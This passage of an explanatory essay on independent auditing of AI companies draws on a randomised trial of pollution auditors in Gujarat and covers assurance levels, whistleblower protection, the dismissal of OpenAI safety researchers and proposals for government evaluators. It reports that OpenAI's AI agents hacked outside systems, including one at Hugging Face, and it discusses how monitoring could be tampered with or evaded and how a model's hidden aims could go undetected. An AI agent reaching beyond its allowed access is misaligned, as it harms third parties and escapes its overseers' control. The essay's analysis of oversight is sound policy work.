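- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
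- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also checked factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, only 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

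The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from choosing more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this difference came from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for exceeding a limit by less than half, but usually did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit. In terms of the formula, honest audits raised *p* for every factory, but *F* was high only for the dirtiest.

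Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, auditors paid a higher fee alone might have kept the money without improving their audits. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory, but warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

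### How much of this applies to AI?

AI companies also choose and pay the people who assess them. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has warned that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. An auditor hired by the company it audits has much the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old system.

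Anthropic has proposed a federal law under which developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Brundage and colleagues support that condition in *Frontier AI Auditing* but don't think it is enough. An auditor may still expect to lose its next contract, or its access to the company's models, if it writes a harsh report.

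Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms and hundreds of factories, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and few people are qualified to audit them. Auditors also need time to learn how such a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in cases like this. California could eventually make assignment easier. In September, its governor signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. A regulator could pick evaluators at random from such a registry and pay them from a levy on developers.

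The larger difference is that two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect similar readings, while AI evaluators have no comparable standard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the test settings. If a second team reached a different result, the first might have been dishonest, or the test might be unreliable.

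Backchecks should therefore work best for claims that have a definite answer. A second team can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported. For the insurer, independent doctors could repeat 20% of the auditor's judgements about refusals. If the auditor had passed 100 clearly wrongful refusals, the doctors would see about 20 of them. Backchecks would do little to verify a claim that a model has no hidden aim, because the second team would have no better way to detect one than the first.

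The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them. The 80% reduction is specific to Gujarat, and nobody has run a similar trial with AI auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can report only what they can find within the company's access rules and their own budget. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an auditor takes on trust. In January 2026, they published the dates and rough costs given below.

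| Level | What auditors do | What they still assume | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system for a few weeks and read selected documents | Most of what the company tells them is true | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | The areas they sample are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
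| 3. High | Monitor the company's models, computing and major decisions for years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Test the monitoring and hardware too, inspect without warning and use several independent teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

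At level 1, a dishonest developer could offer its best-behaved system for testing and not mention a riskier one that only its staff use. Level 2 auditors confirm that the model they test is the one customers get, and they can catch carelessness or cherry-picked test results. They could still miss a secret training run, because it would leave no trace in the records they sampled. At level 3, auditors track all the developer's computing and should notice a large secret run. But if the developer had tampered with the monitoring software, the records would look normal.

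Level 4 is the only level at which auditors assume the monitoring itself may be compromised. They take apart hardware samples to look for tampering, and specialists try to defeat the checks. Several teams that share no tools or data reach their own conclusions, so the company would have to deceive all of them. This is why Brundage and colleagues say only level 4 can rule out material deception, meaning deception large enough to change the conclusion. That remains a design goal because nobody has yet carried out such an audit. Level 4 also relies partly on hardware attestation, which is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the server.

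Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 for the leading companies. A favourable report at either level is therefore much better evidence against negligence than against fraud. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo, and might benefit if audits became more common. They nonetheless say openly how little the cheaper audits can detect.

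### What better audits cost

Deeper access lets auditors check a company's claims against its own records, but the company has to reveal secrets. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but told its employees not to share some categories of information, including model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, describes both arrangements.

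Companies can limit the risk of leaks without turning auditors away, for instance by having them work on company premises or by letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material. Secure testing environments can also stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for them next time. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

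Rules about who may audit reduce conflicts of interest, but they also exclude people with expertise. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their income. An auditor that specialises in advanced AI would struggle to stay below that limit because it has so few possible clients. Many experts also own shares in an AI company or recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit of a company they own shares in, but let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks. They also suggest creating a body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron collapsed.

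Continuous monitoring can detect changes made after the audit. The insurer might keep the same model but change its instructions or switch off a filter, and monitoring software could alert the auditor the same day. Monitoring requires permanent access and specialised staff, which is partly why the upper levels cost millions of dollars a year. It can also weaken auditors' independence, because those who work with the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them.

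A cheaper way to deal with the same problem is for the insurer's certificate to name the model version, its safety settings and the kinds of request it handles, and to lapse if any of them changes. Auditors don't yet agree on how large a change must be to count. If every small change cancelled the certificate, the insurer might put off correcting a known mistake to avoid paying for another review.

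### Protecting people who speak up

Employees may know about a false claim before any auditor does. In the earlier example, if employees willing to report the skipped tests raised the chance of detection from 10% to 20%, the expected fine would rise to €60 million and the lie would no longer be profitable. Brundage and colleagues propose protected reporting channels and, at level 4, rewards for revealing undeclared computing. An employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so inspectors should treat a report as a reason to check the records.

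California's SB-53 protects whistleblowers at leading AI companies, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. It mainly covers employees who work on the most serious safety risks. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law wouldn't help an employee of the insurer who revealed that reviewers spend one minute on each file. That person would have to rely on other employment or insurance law.

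Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law for AI. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers. OpenAI also called for whistleblower protection in a June policy paper, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In a letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) included mandatory independent audits among its minimum demands but listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserve attention.

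### The dismissals at OpenAI

In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked systems including one belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR's staff and a contractor from Redwood work in its offices for six days to study what had happened, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The investigators' main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

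On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on the app Signal. About a week later, the company fired all three.

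OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the breach went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in their own letter. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

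The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with the outside researcher, and that he had removed company secrets from it first. Wang said the company told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny leaking confidential information, as does the outside researcher.

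The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, and it generally keeps employment matters private. An employer can have good reasons to punish a leak, even by someone who has raised safety concerns. But outsiders who see only a general accusation and a denial can't tell a justified dismissal from retaliation.

In an open letter, the researchers warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals could make their former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company not to use the case as a pretext for ending its work with outside assessors (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI did not end that work, as its November agreements with four assessors show. The effect on employees is harder to check, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so publicly.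 Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties, which is significant but secondhand evidence.

If a company's rules don't make clear which conversations are allowed, employees may decide it's safest to tell an auditor nothing, even if the company doesn't intend to silence them. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can interact with auditors. Regulators could require companies to specify what staff may share and through which channels. Regulators could also ask an independent person to review the evidence whenever a company dismisses someone who has recently helped an audit.

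### Government evaluators inside companies

Three members of the US House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make the government responsible for much of this work. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the draft the strongest of three competing proposals. The other two rely on independent verification organisations. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is improving.

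Developers would no longer choose who tested their models. Evaluators would also see models that only the company's own staff use, which an audit of public products would miss. But developers would have to trust the government with some of their most valuable secrets, and the public would have to trust it not to interfere with the results.

Recent events give some reason to worry about interference. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests advanced models for the US government, has respected technical staff but little money or authority. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head four days after he started. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The draft law would give CAISI power over developers, including power to make them limit how quickly their models'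 abilities grow, but this wouldn't by itself protect CAISI from the White House.

Evaluators who spend every day inside a company may also come to see things as its employees do. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that auditors can't stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, but each visited a factory for only about three days a year. Congress could require evaluators to move between companies and have a second team, perhaps from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeat a random share of their tests. A legal right to publish both sets of results would make it harder for the company or the White House to hide bad results.
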